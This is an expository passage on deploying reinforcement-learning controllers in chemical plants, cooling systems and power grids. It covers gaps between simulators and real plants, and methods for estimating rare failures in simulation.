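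*Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) introduced the method on a simulated chemical plant. Zhu, Cui and colleagues described their work in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) as a first step towards controlling real plants. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022), by Zhu, Takami and colleagues, presents a later version designed to keep improving the policy even when engineers choose poor settings for the algorithm. All three papers concern the vinyl acetate process, so they provide no direct evidence about the butadiene column. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) classes this line of work as model-free, but the algorithm still needs a simulator for training.

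The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. In a joint announcement with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) said the simulator came from the plant's design information, but Control Global reports that the team used operating data. Both may be true, since engineers often take a model's structure from design documents and calibrate it with data. Neither account gives error figures for the simulator.

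After training, engineers compared the policy's proposed actions with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then with live data. If they couldn't explain an action or the energy benefit was unclear, they retrained the policy. For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system.

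The policy then controlled both valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At their former pace, operators would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. Fixed rules limited the policy's commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off. Sakura said that nobody had to take over and that the column made no off-specification product.

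According to interviews in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The answers they received may therefore partly explain why there were no takeovers. A log of those calls and the state of the column during each one would have helped show how close the policy came to being rejected.

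### From a 35-day test to routine use

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the companies announced formal adoption a year later. Yokogawa (2023) reported that control remained stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and that steam use and the associated carbon dioxide fell by 40%. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a quarter of all the column's steam, for example, total steam use would have fallen by only 10%. The companies do not give the quantity of steam or the dates of the baseline period.

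The saving is also relative to manual control, so even if it is real and large, it is a poor guide to how much RL would save on a column that PID or MPC already controls well.

Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the policy changed. The company announced in 2023 that the same control model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. But according to the later interviews article, a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The two accounts might refer to different shutdowns, or "the same model" might include an updated version. Until that is clear, the announcement is weak evidence that one fixed policy can keep working after the plant changes.

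According to Sakura, by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. This shows that a simulation-trained policy can be practical on a production column. But Control Global does not define a model-related problem or report how often operators switched the policy off. The staff in Yokogawa's interviews were already building another version, which they hoped would hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, so the four years may cover several policies. Even four years without a failure would set only a loose upper limit on the rate of rare failures.

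### The Fadhili gas plant

In 2025, Yokogawa applied the same algorithm to a larger process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's acid gas removal unit uses an amine solution to absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the solution to drive off these gases so the plant can reuse it.

Yokogawa (2025) said its engineers first trained several RL agents in a simulator and evaluated their reliability. The engineers then introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until the agents controlled its core process. The agents work through the plant's existing control system, which keeps its safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulator tests included a wide range of disturbances, but does not list them.

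Yokogawa reported that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, but called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was under way. In the announcement, it did not say who made the measurements, how long they lasted or what earlier period they were compared with. Aramco's representative praised the project in the same announcement but gave no figures, and Engineer Live repeated Yokogawa's numbers without independently checking them.

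The amine and steam savings may largely be one effect. If "amine usage" means the flow of solution around the unit, reducing it also reduces the steam needed to heat the solution. The flow can fall for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as a lower gas throughput or less hydrogen sulphide in the feed. It can also fall too far, leaving too much hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas. Yokogawa reported better process stability but no measurements of the treated gas.

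The announcement also mentions a significant decrease in manual intervention but doesn't give the number before or after. A fall from 100 interventions a day to 20, for example, would help operators a lot, but the agents would still need help 20 times a day.

### Cooling trials with a proper comparison

An older project by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, offers much better evidence about savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of an RL agent on two plants that supply chilled water for air conditioning. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The algorithm was similar to one that already controlled cooling in Google's data centres.

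The agent learned from operating records and from its own actions on the live equipment, rather than through sim-to-real transfer, because the team had no accurate simulator of either plant. Every five minutes, it considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings, using an ensemble of neural networks to predict each one's energy use and effect on 24 operating limits. The agent discarded combinations that seemed likely to break a limit, then usually chose one with low predicted energy use. Occasionally it favoured a combination with uncertain predictions to gain information. The team retrained the networks every day.

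Each trial lasted three months. The agent and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and demand. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The team had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so the savings were not merely the result of comparing the agent with a badly set up controller.

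The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran near capacity and the agent had fewer choices. Both trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so savings over a full year could differ. The agent improved during the trials, but the team could not separate the effects of extra data, software fixes and cooler weather.

The agent stayed within the operating limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Building managers could accept small violations, but breaking some limits on a chemical reactor even once could be dangerous.

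### What went wrong in the cooling trials

Luo and colleagues report that early versions of the model made little use of the agent's actions when predicting energy use. The conventional controller had repeated many of the same settings throughout the records, so the model could predict well from the weather and the load alone. Reactors A and B posed a similar problem, because normal operation did not show how the cooling valve affected the reactor.

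The usual prediction error did not reveal this fault, so the team wrote specific tests. In one, they had the model predict how energy use would change if one chiller ran instead of two, then compared the prediction with engineering knowledge and recorded data. They also trained only on data from the agent's more varied actions, discarding about ten times as much data from the conventional controller. Few operators of hazardous plants would let an agent experiment that much.

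The agent also had to respect 59 restrictions on its actions. Building managers had never needed to write down such rules precisely, and some combinations of them left the agent with no permitted action. Engineers had to find the conflicts and relax some of the rules.

The plants changed during operation. Heat exchangers fouled. Sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. Other sensors stuck at one value or gave physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but some were found only after the building's control system had taken over from the agent.

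The control task caused some difficulties. In cold weather, some plants can cool water without running their chillers' compressors, which changes both the available actions and the limits. Water flow responds to a command within about five minutes, but a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours. The team used hand-written rules to choose the number of chillers and left faster adjustments to the learned model. Each action had to be chosen within a minute, so the team limited the agent's search.

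The trials were too short to test these remedies separately. They show that the complete system saved energy, but not how much of the saving came from RL and how much from the hand-written rules.

Other live tests in buildings have been smaller. Luo and colleagues note that most research on RL for heating and cooling does not go beyond simulation. The exceptions they list include tests in one room of an office, on one floor of another, and on the hot-water systems of 20 houses. Despite the savings reported elsewhere, heat in the Darmstadt heating network cost slightly more under the learned policy than under the old controller.

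### Systems that only advise

Other plants use learned models to advise operators, who decide whether to act. In November 2026, the German chemical company Evonik said that such models were in use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. An article in Chemical Processing describes them as grey-box models, which combine machine learning with equations for the chemistry and thermodynamics. They draw on more than a million simulations run in advance, so they can recommend operating conditions within seconds. The article does not describe them as RL.

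Average daily steam use on a column that separates 1-butene fell by 6% after Evonik introduced an operator dashboard in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant could account for part of the fall. Evonik is developing a way to send the models' results to its control systems automatically, but in its published method, operators review each recommendation first.

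In an advisory trial, the model and the operators together produce the measured saving, so a good record does not establish that the model could run the plant in closed loop, without operators approving its actions. If an operator rejects a bad recommendation, the plant never reaches the state it would have led to, and nobody learns whether the model could have recovered. Advisory trials could still provide valuable evidence if companies recorded every rejection and the reason for it, because this would give a direct count of the actions operators considered unwise.

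Control is also slower when the policy only advises operators. The ENEOS operators would have had to review 96 recommendations a day if the policy had issued one every 15 minutes. Operators could not review each correction in a task that needs one every few seconds.

The coal-plant trials of DeepThermal described earlier also relied on operators to carry out its advice. The offline policies for data-centre cooling controlled the units directly, but temperatures in that equipment usually change slowly enough for people to step in.

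### What the industrial record leaves out

The ENEOS policy moved valves that operators had adjusted every 15 minutes, and the DeepMind agent acted every five minutes. At that pace, an operator may have time to notice a mistake and switch the controller off. These results provide little evidence about fast hazards such as compressor surge, a reversal of flow that can develop within seconds.

Interlocks make a policy's failures harder to see. Suppose a policy drove a column's level to its shutdown limit once a month and an interlock stopped the plant safely each time. A report that mentioned only accidents would make the policy look safe. Comparing interlock trips with and without the policy would expose the problem, but no company account of ENEOS or Fadhili includes these figures.

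Suppliers also have a commercial reason to announce good results. Yokogawa began selling an RL control service in February 2023, a month before it announced ENEOS's formal adoption of the technology. Vague reporting also occurs outside RL. Rockwell Automation (2026) announced that an autonomous control system had cut refrigeration energy use by 17% at a frozen-food producer, but the text of the announcement gives the figure as a 17% increase in energy efficiency, which would cut energy use by about 14.5% for the same cooling. The announcement gives no baseline period for either figure.

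Even if every published figure were accurate, the choice of which projects to publish could mislead. Suppose 100 plants tried learned controllers, and their measured savings averaged 2% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 34 plants would use more energy than before. If companies announced only savings above 5%, outsiders would see about 27 projects with an average saving of 8%, and none of the 34 that used more energy.

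Long failure-free records can mislead in the same way. If 20 controllers each had a 30% chance of a serious failure every year, about five would still go four years without one. Companies would probably remove many of the others, so the controllers still running would look much more reliable than the original 20. The ENEOS controller may be far more reliable than these, but one successful installation is not enough to tell how many comparable projects failed or never reached the plant.

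The choice of process also biases the result. ENEOS deliberately picked a column with useful data, a clear objective and no satisfactory automatic controller. That was sensible engineering, but the result does not represent chemical processes in general.

A more useful record would list each policy's hours in control, every takeover and its cause, every interlock trip, and the date of each new version. It would also need to begin when a project starts, because if companies register only the controllers that reach routine use, the count will still omit policies that engineers rejected in the simulator, operators refused to follow, or managers abandoned after a week of poor results on the plant.

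## Dynamics and events that a digital twin leaves out

A policy's record covers only the conditions that arose while it controlled the plant, however long it ran. For all other conditions, engineers depend on the simulator, which can be wrong in three ways. A parameter may have the wrong value, the equations may omit part of the plant's behaviour, or the simulator may be unable to simulate an event that can happen at the plant.

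| Error | Example on a cooled reactor | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | Heat-transfer coefficient 20% too high | Calibration and plant tests, or randomisation over the plausible range |
| Missing dynamics | Cooling valve that sticks, then jumps | New equations or a learned correction, based on tests that provoke the effect |
| Missing scenario | One blocked intake stops both cooling pumps | Hazard reviews and accident records, then faults programmed into the simulator |

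Calibration cannot repair missing dynamics, such as friction in a valve. Suppose friction holds the valve still until the command differs from its position by 2 points, and the valve then jumps to the commanded position. A controller with integral action keeps changing its command while the valve is stuck. When the valve jumps, it moves too far, so the temperature passes its target and the cycle starts again in the other direction. A simulator with a frictionless valve has no parameter for this behaviour. Once engineers add the friction to the simulator, they can calibrate or randomise the 2-point threshold.

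Digital twins also commonly omit delays, the mixed flow of steam and water when coolant starts to boil, and electrical controls that act within a single cycle of alternating current. Fouling can involve either a wrong parameter or missing dynamics. If a heat exchanger gets dirty and the twin still uses the old heat-transfer coefficient, the parameter is wrong. Dynamics are missing if the exchanger fouls faster when water flows slowly and the twin has no equation for that.

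A simulator with perfect equations can still lack scenarios. An operator may leave a valve shut after a test, or a technician may connect two sensors the wrong way round. A thermometer may stick at 80 °C in a reactor that normally runs at 80 °C, so a check for impossible readings would miss the fault. Designers can program such faults, but drawing each one independently underestimates how often they occur together. Suppose each of two cooling pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, such as a fault in a common power supply or the same maintenance mistake, both fail together about once in 900 attempts.

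### Predicting accidents that no plant has had

Simulators can still make useful predictions about events that have never occurred at a plant. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993, includes 20 programmed disturbances, such as sticking cooling valves and a slow drift in the reaction rate. Nuclear engineers use physics codes to calculate what would happen if a large pipe broke, although almost no operating reactor has had such an accident.

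Conservation laws are the most dependable part of these calculations. If a vessel holding 50 tonnes of boiling water loses its water supply while receiving 10 MW of heat, conservation of energy gives the time it takes to boil dry. Boiling a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 MJ, so the vessel loses 4.4 kg a second and is dry after about three hours. Engineers can trust that figure without having seen such an accident, provided the heat input is right.

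The metal's temperature after the water has gone is much less certain, because it depends on formulas for how steam cools a hot surface. Engineers obtain these formulas from separate-effects experiments, which isolate one phenomenon, such as steam flowing past a single heated rod. They then test the whole code against scaled-down plants in which many phenomena interact. A prediction is credible if its pressures, temperatures and flow rates stay within the ranges the experiments covered. Outside those ranges, the code still produces a number, but that number may have little physical basis.

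Records of normal operation cannot fill this gap. Suppose two versions of a reactor model agree below 95 °C, but above that temperature one includes a side reaction that releases extra heat. The real reactor has always run between 75 and 85 °C, so its records fit both versions equally well, as the earlier records fitted Models A and B. Small changes to the valve opening could distinguish Model A from Model B, but a plant test to distinguish these two versions would have to heat the reactor above 95 °C. A chemist can settle the question safely by heating a few grams of the mixture in a calorimeter.

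However, if nobody has listed a fault, the chemist will not run an experiment to measure it, and the simulator will have no parameter for it to randomise. Designers can still add arbitrary disturbances and delays during training, which may help if the fault's effects happen to resemble them.

### The training simulator before Three Mile Island

The best-documented cases of such omissions come from simulators used to train human operators or plan power grids, and none of them involved RL.

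On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pressuriser is a tank, partly filled with steam, that keeps the reactor's cooling water at high pressure. As coolant escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators did not recognise the leak for more than two hours.

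The presidential inquiry, the TMI Commission, found that the operators' training simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the reactor pressure fell, so more practice on it would not have shown them this combination. Candidates from the plant had scored above the national average in their licensing examinations, but a good test result is weak evidence of how someone will handle conditions that the test leaves out.

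Operators' simulator training also left out accidents with several failures, and the regulator required licence applicants to analyse only single failures. On the day of the accident, valves that should have been open to let emergency water reach the steam generators were shut, possibly since a test two days earlier. Operators told the commission that a maintenance tag had covered the indicator light for one of the valves.

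Before the accident, staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, had pointed out that the pressuriser level could confuse operators. In 1978, an NRC inspector also raised concerns about how operators had shut off emergency cooling during a 1977 incident at another plant, Davis-Besse, but got no action for about five months. Engineers who list faults for a simulator therefore need reports from similar plants as well as their own. After the accident, the NRC set criteria for training simulators in Regulatory Guide 1.149.

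### The western blackout of August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the power grid of western North America broke into four parts, and 7.49 million customers lost supply. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed the event in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. A heavily loaded line in the Pacific Northwest sagged towards a tree and failed. Five minutes later, two smaller lines failed and faulty protection equipment began to disconnect 13 generators at a hydroelectric plant. Power started to surge back and forth between north and south. The surges grew, and about 75 seconds later the main link to California separated.

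The three engineers then ran the same sequence through the standard model, which the region's utilities had assembled for planning. In the simulation, the oscillations died away and the grid stayed stable. The voltage did not decay as it had on the day, and the frequency dipped only 60% as far as recorded.

Engineers describe such oscillations by a damping ratio $\zeta$. Each swing is $e^{-2\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$ times as large as the last, so swings shrink when $\zeta$ is positive and grow when it is negative. In a later study, the consultancy Powertech Labs calculated a damping ratio of 8.1% for the standard model, which makes each swing about 40% smaller than the last. Just before the break-up, the measured ratio was −7.62%, which makes each swing about 60% larger.

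Kosterev and colleagues had to make several changes before the simulation matched the recordings. They modelled the controls of the direct-current link to Los Angeles in detail and added the automatic signals that raise the output of hydroelectric plants. They also removed a response to falling frequency that many steam turbines did not provide in practice, and represented the voltage controls of plants on the lower Columbia River. The simulated oscillations still died away too readily until the team modelled the electric motors running air conditioners and irrigation pumps on a hot Saturday.

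| Stage | Recorded | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillations begin | 0.266 Hz, damping near 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After hydroelectric plants raise output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

The match is impressive, but the team made the changes after the event and checked them against the same recordings. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs also reproduced the growing oscillations with different changes, altering how the loads responded to voltage but including no motors. In their model, adjusting stabilisers at three power plants in southern California eliminated the instability. Kosterev and colleagues found instead that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented the outage. They objected that the rival model did not account for the likely makeup of the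 loads, and that a good fit to one event might not carry over to others.

Their objection is reasonable, but it rests on engineering knowledge, since both models could reproduce the instability. Even good recordings of a major accident may not show which model is right or which repair would work best. Kosterev (2013), in *System Model Validation*, later said that engineers could tune load models to explain past events, but such models could predict future responses only in principle, not in detail.

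Engineers had also known about many of the model's faults beforehand. John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote in the same discussion that a working group had reported nearly all of them some years earlier. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the utilities had approved but not carried out the group's recommendations. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the western grid's coordinating council responded to the blackout by requiring performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years.

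### Solar plants that cut their output

Solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose behaviour depends largely on software settings. When a fault briefly lowers the grid's voltage, an inverter may keep supplying current, pause or disconnect. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* describes four disturbances in California in which solar plants behaved in ways the simulation models had not shown. After one of them, an industry survey found that most large solar plants paused when the voltage fell below roughly 86–90% of normal, and about half needed more than a second to recover fully. Most grid planners said the models they had received from plant owners contained errors that made them unusable.

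The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main grids, said in its *Industry Webinar* that it still did not know the settings of about half the solar capacity in the West, because its alert covered only the larger plants. In *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues* (2023), NERC judged the risk greatest for solar plants, although wind farms and batteries had similar modelling problems.

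NERC (2025) counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which plants with inverters unexpectedly reduced their output. The reductions totalled nearly 15,000 MW, of which about 10,000 MW came between 2020 and 2024. The number of such plants grew over the same period, so the totals do not show that individual plants became less reliable. NERC identified poor models as a contributing cause and found that the models used in connection studies had not reflected how the plants behaved.

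Planners' models had these faults regardless of RL, but training a policy in such a model would build its faults into the controller. Su and colleagues warn that inaccurate dynamics in a simulator can lead to unsafe actions. For example, if 1,000 MW of solar power always rides through voltage dips in the simulator, a policy could learn to keep too little other generation in reserve.

### How a learned controller widens the gap

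A simulator is usually most accurate where the plant has already run. A policy earns part of its reward by leaving that region, for example by running closer to a temperature limit or at a lower flow. At half the flow, a pump may need only about an eighth of the power. If the slower water also makes the heat exchanger foul faster, the reward from a twin with a fixed heat-transfer coefficient will include the power saving but not the fouling. Training can therefore steer a plant towards the conditions where an omission matters, which is a form of the model exploitation described earlier.

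Aljalbout and colleagues note that robot simulators rarely model the drop in battery voltage under heavy load, which matters most when a robot works at the limit of its performance. A policy that has learned to use full motor torque then has less torque available than it had in simulation. The equivalent on a plant might be a cooling system that delivers less than its rated capacity on the hottest day of the year.

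Control engineers met a related problem decades ago in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while they run. Mathematicians had proved many of these controllers stable, on the assumption that the designer knew the basic form of the plant's equations. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what could happen when this assumption was slightly wrong. They simulated a plant whose response from input $u$ to output $y$ was

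$$\frac{2}{s+1}\times\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

where $s$ is the variable that engineers use to describe how a system responds at different frequencies. The first factor is a slow response that takes about a second, and the designer knows it. The second contains faster dynamics, which die away in roughly a fifteenth of a second and which the designer has left out.

With the setpoint at zero, the controller applies $u = -k\,y$ and adjusts its gain at the rate

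$$\frac{dk}{dt} = y^2$$

The square is never negative, so $k$ never falls. If a constant disturbance shifts the measured output, the controller can reduce the error but not remove it, so $k$ keeps rising. This is harmless in the designer's simplified model, where the loop is stable for every positive gain. With the faster dynamics included, the loop becomes unstable once $k$ exceeds about 17.

The failure can take a long time to appear. With a disturbance $d$, the output settles near $d/(1+2k)$, so the gain $k$ rises at a rate of about $d^2/(1+2k)^2$. If the gain starts at 0.65, as it did for Rohrs and colleagues, a disturbance of 3 would take it to the limit in about 13 minutes, and a disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours. For nearly all that time, the output would look steady and the error would be shrinking. Rohrs and colleagues found the same outcome with oscillating disturbances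 at every frequency they tried.

A policy that stops learning before deployment cannot drift in this way, but training may give it too high a gain. In the simplified model, a gain of 5 lets through 9% of a steady disturbance, while a gain of 20 lets through only 2.4%. A reward based on tracking error alone would favour the gain of 20, which is unstable on the real plant. Randomising the two numbers in the known factor would not reliably reveal this instability, for the same reason that randomising the actuator's strength did not reveal a missing delay. A penalty on large or rapid control actions would help, but the designer would have to choose its size without knowing what the simulator omits. A policy that continues learning at the plant could also drift as the adaptive controllers did, if a persistent disturbance pushes its parameters in one direction.

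Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the time were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. Control theorists disputed this. When the paper appeared in a journal in 1985, the editor noted that it had prompted discussion for years, and the journal printed a commentary by Karl Åström alongside it. Engineers have since found ways to limit the drift, such as capping the gains or pausing the adjustment when the error is no larger than the noise. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* proposes a solution for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure, a condition that few process plants meet.

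### Drift after commissioning

Feedback control can hide the equipment ageing that makes a twin go out of date. As a heat exchanger fouls, the controller opens the cooling valve further to keep the temperature on target, so a temperature chart shows nothing unusual.

Reactor B, with its original controller, can lose much of its safety margin in the meantime. When clean, it can recover from deviations of up to 12 °C. If fouling makes each point of valve opening a quarter less effective, and the valve has to stay 4 points further open to carry the normal heat load, only 6 of its 10 spare points remain.

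| | Clean exchanger | Fouled exchanger |
|---|---|---|
| Typical temperature deviation in normal operation | 0.12 °C | 0.13 °C |
| Spare valve opening | 10 points | 6 points |
| Largest deviation from which the reactor can recover | 12 °C | 5.4 °C |

Normal operation looks almost the same, but the recovery limit has fallen by more than half. A policy trained on the clean reactor might not open the valve fully until the deviation reached 6 °C, which would now be too late. Engineers could detect the change by tracking the average valve position, or by comparing the commands the plant needs with those the twin predicts.

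Settings can also differ from the model without any physical wear. NERC compared records for 150 solar, wind and battery plants, including their droop settings, which determine how much a plant changes its output when the grid's frequency moves. The droop values that owners reported from the site matched those in the grid-wide model in only 30% of cases for high frequencies and 46% for low ones. Not all of this mismatch is drift, because even two entries by the same owner on the same form often disagreed. But many owners could not supply basic settings without help from manufacturers or consultants, so planners had no easy way to tell whether a plant had changed.

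NERC recommends that owners keep the model accurate throughout a plant's life and study any settings change that affects performance before making it. *Level 3 alert for solar inverters from nation's power grid reliability council* (pv magazine, 2025) reports that a further NERC alert asked planners and owners to check that their models represent the installed equipment. NERC describes the actions in that alert as voluntary. For a learned controller, the equivalent would be to retest the policy whenever someone replaces a valve, retunes a lower-level PID loop or updates an instrument's firmware.

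Operators can also measure some safety margins directly. According to Hauer's figures for 10 August 1996, the damping ratio of the north–south oscillation fell from 8.4% in the morning to 3.7% when one major line failed shortly before 3 p.m. and 3.5% when another failed at about 3.42 p.m. Those measurements contained a warning that operators could not have got from the standard model. The Bonneville Power Administration, which operates much of the grid in the Northwest, later began a project to send small test signals through the direct-current link and calculate the damping from the grid's response. Such tests can track how close a plant is to instability even when nobody knows which equation is missing from the model, but only for the kind of instability that the signal excites.

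## Finding and estimating rare failures in simulation

Once designers have programmed a disturbance into a simulator, they can test a policy against it as often as computing time allows. They may want to find a sequence of disturbances that makes the policy fail, so they can correct the fault. They may also want to estimate how often the policy would fail, to decide whether to use it. One failing run is enough to start a repair, but it gives almost no information about how often the policy would fail.

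*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method for estimating the probability can do all three, because it has to find failures along the way. A search that stops at the first failure can't estimate the probability, because one failure doesn't show how often failures occur.

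Common failures are easy to find, and their rate is easy to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) includes a simulated reactor, modelled on a real incident, that can run away above 480 K. A standard RL agent with a poor starting point broke the safety limit in three of ten test episodes. Ten episodes were enough to reject that agent, but we would learn very little from testing an agent that fails once in a million episodes the same way.

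### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest estimate, called Monte Carlo sampling, draws disturbances from the distribution $P$ that engineers expect at the plant, runs the policy $n$ times and divides the number of failures by $n$. If the true failure probability is $p$, the standard error of the estimate relative to $p$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating $p$ with a relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, or about $100/p$ runs. For $p = 10^{-6}$, that is 100 million runs. Frontier's cooling model takes about nine minutes to simulate a day, so 100 million one-day runs would take one processor about 1,700 years.

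### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which offline RL uses to reweight past runs, can also make failures common. It draws the disturbances from a different distribution $q$, the proposal, and then corrects for having done so. Let $\mathbf{1}_F(x)$ be 1 if disturbance $x$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

$$p = \int \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,P(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}_F(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

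where the $x_i$ come from $q$. If the proposal makes a failure a thousand times more likely than it really is, that failure counts as a thousandth of one. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $P$ can.

Suppose the change in a reactor's feed temperature, $x$, is measured in standard deviations and follows a standard normal distribution, and the policy fails when $x$ exceeds 5. The failure probability is about $2.9\times10^{-7}$, so plain sampling needs about 350 million runs to estimate it with a 10% relative standard error.

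If designers instead draw $x$ from a normal distribution centred on 5, half the runs fail. The weight is $w(x) = e^{12.5-5x}$, so a failure at $x = 5$ counts as 3.7 millionths of a failure and one at $x = 6$ as 25 billionths. The average of $\mathbf{1}_F w^2$ under this proposal distribution is $e^{25}$ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, or about $6.7p^2$. Subtracting $p^2$ leaves a variance of $5.7p^2$ per run. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes $5.7/0.1^2$, or about 570 runs.

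The best possible proposal is $P$ restricted to the failures, because every weight would then equal $p$ and a single run would give the exact answer. Building it requires knowing $p$ and where the failures lie, so practical methods try to approach it in stages.

### A small error around the wrong answer

Suppose the reactor also fails when $x$ falls below −4, because cold feed lets unreacted material build up until it reacts all at once. The true failure probability is then about $3.2\times10^{-5}$. The proposal centred on 5 produces such a cold feed about once in $10^{19}$ draws, so the 570 runs would still give an estimate near $2.9\times10^{-7}$, which is more than 100 times too low. The reported error would still be near 10%, because it is calculated from the scatter among the sampled failures and cannot account for a region with no samples.

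Mixing in some draws from the original distribution, a common precaution, does little here. If a tenth of the 570 runs came from $P$, there would still be a 99.8% chance that those 57 runs included no cold-feed failures. A million runs from $P$ would be too few to measure $2.9\times10^{-7}$, but they would produce about 32 cold-feed failures and expose the mistake. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines several proposals so that different ones can cover different kinds of failure.

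Long runs make the estimate very noisy, as in off-policy evaluation, because the weights of many steps are multiplied together. Shifting disturbances unrelated to the failure adds to the noise. Corso and colleagues find that earlier adaptive methods perform poorly on long sequences, and instead make the proposal depend on the current state. On a plant, such a proposal could leave the disturbances unchanged until the reactor was already warm, then shift them more strongly.

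### Four ways to search

All four methods in the table run the policy in the simulator many times and use the results to choose the next disturbances. Two of them need a graded score of how close each run came to failing, such as its peak temperature.

| Method | Inputs besides the simulator and policy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Disturbance distribution, graded score, family of possible proposals | A proposal, then a failure probability |
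| Subset simulation | Disturbance distribution, graded score | A failure probability and a set of failing runs |
| Adaptive stress testing | Disturbance probabilities, definition of failure | The most likely failing run it can find |
| Adversarial search | Permitted disturbances, definition of failure, usually a score | One or more failing runs |

**Cross-entropy method.** *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) sets out the version with several levels:

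1. Draw a batch of disturbances from the current proposal, starting with $P$, and run the policy on each.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the worst runs pass, for example the worst 10%.
3. Refit the proposal to those runs, weighting each by $P/q$. For a normal distribution of fixed width, the new centre is their weighted average.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the real failure limit, then use the final proposal for importance sampling.

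In the example with failures only above 5, the thresholds would be about 1.3, 3.0, 4.6 and 5, and the centre would move from 0 to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 5.2. The calculation takes about 4,600 runs, with 1,000 at each of the four levels and a final 570.

The method breaks down when the chosen family cannot match the shape of the failures. If the policy fails equally beyond +5 and −5, the weighted average of the worst disturbances is close to zero, so the proposal barely moves. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied the method to complete driving systems, which had so many variables that each refit required solving an optimisation problem.

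**Subset simulation.** A rare failure can also be broken into a chain of more common events. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe and the last is the failure itself, then

$$p = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

The algorithm starts with a batch of ordinary simulation runs and keeps the worst 10%, whose mildest score becomes the first threshold. To refill the batch with runs past this threshold, it makes small random changes to the disturbances in the runs it kept. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the original probabilities, and it always rejects a change that takes the run back below the threshold. It then keeps the worst 10% of the new batch to set the next threshold, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches the failure limit.

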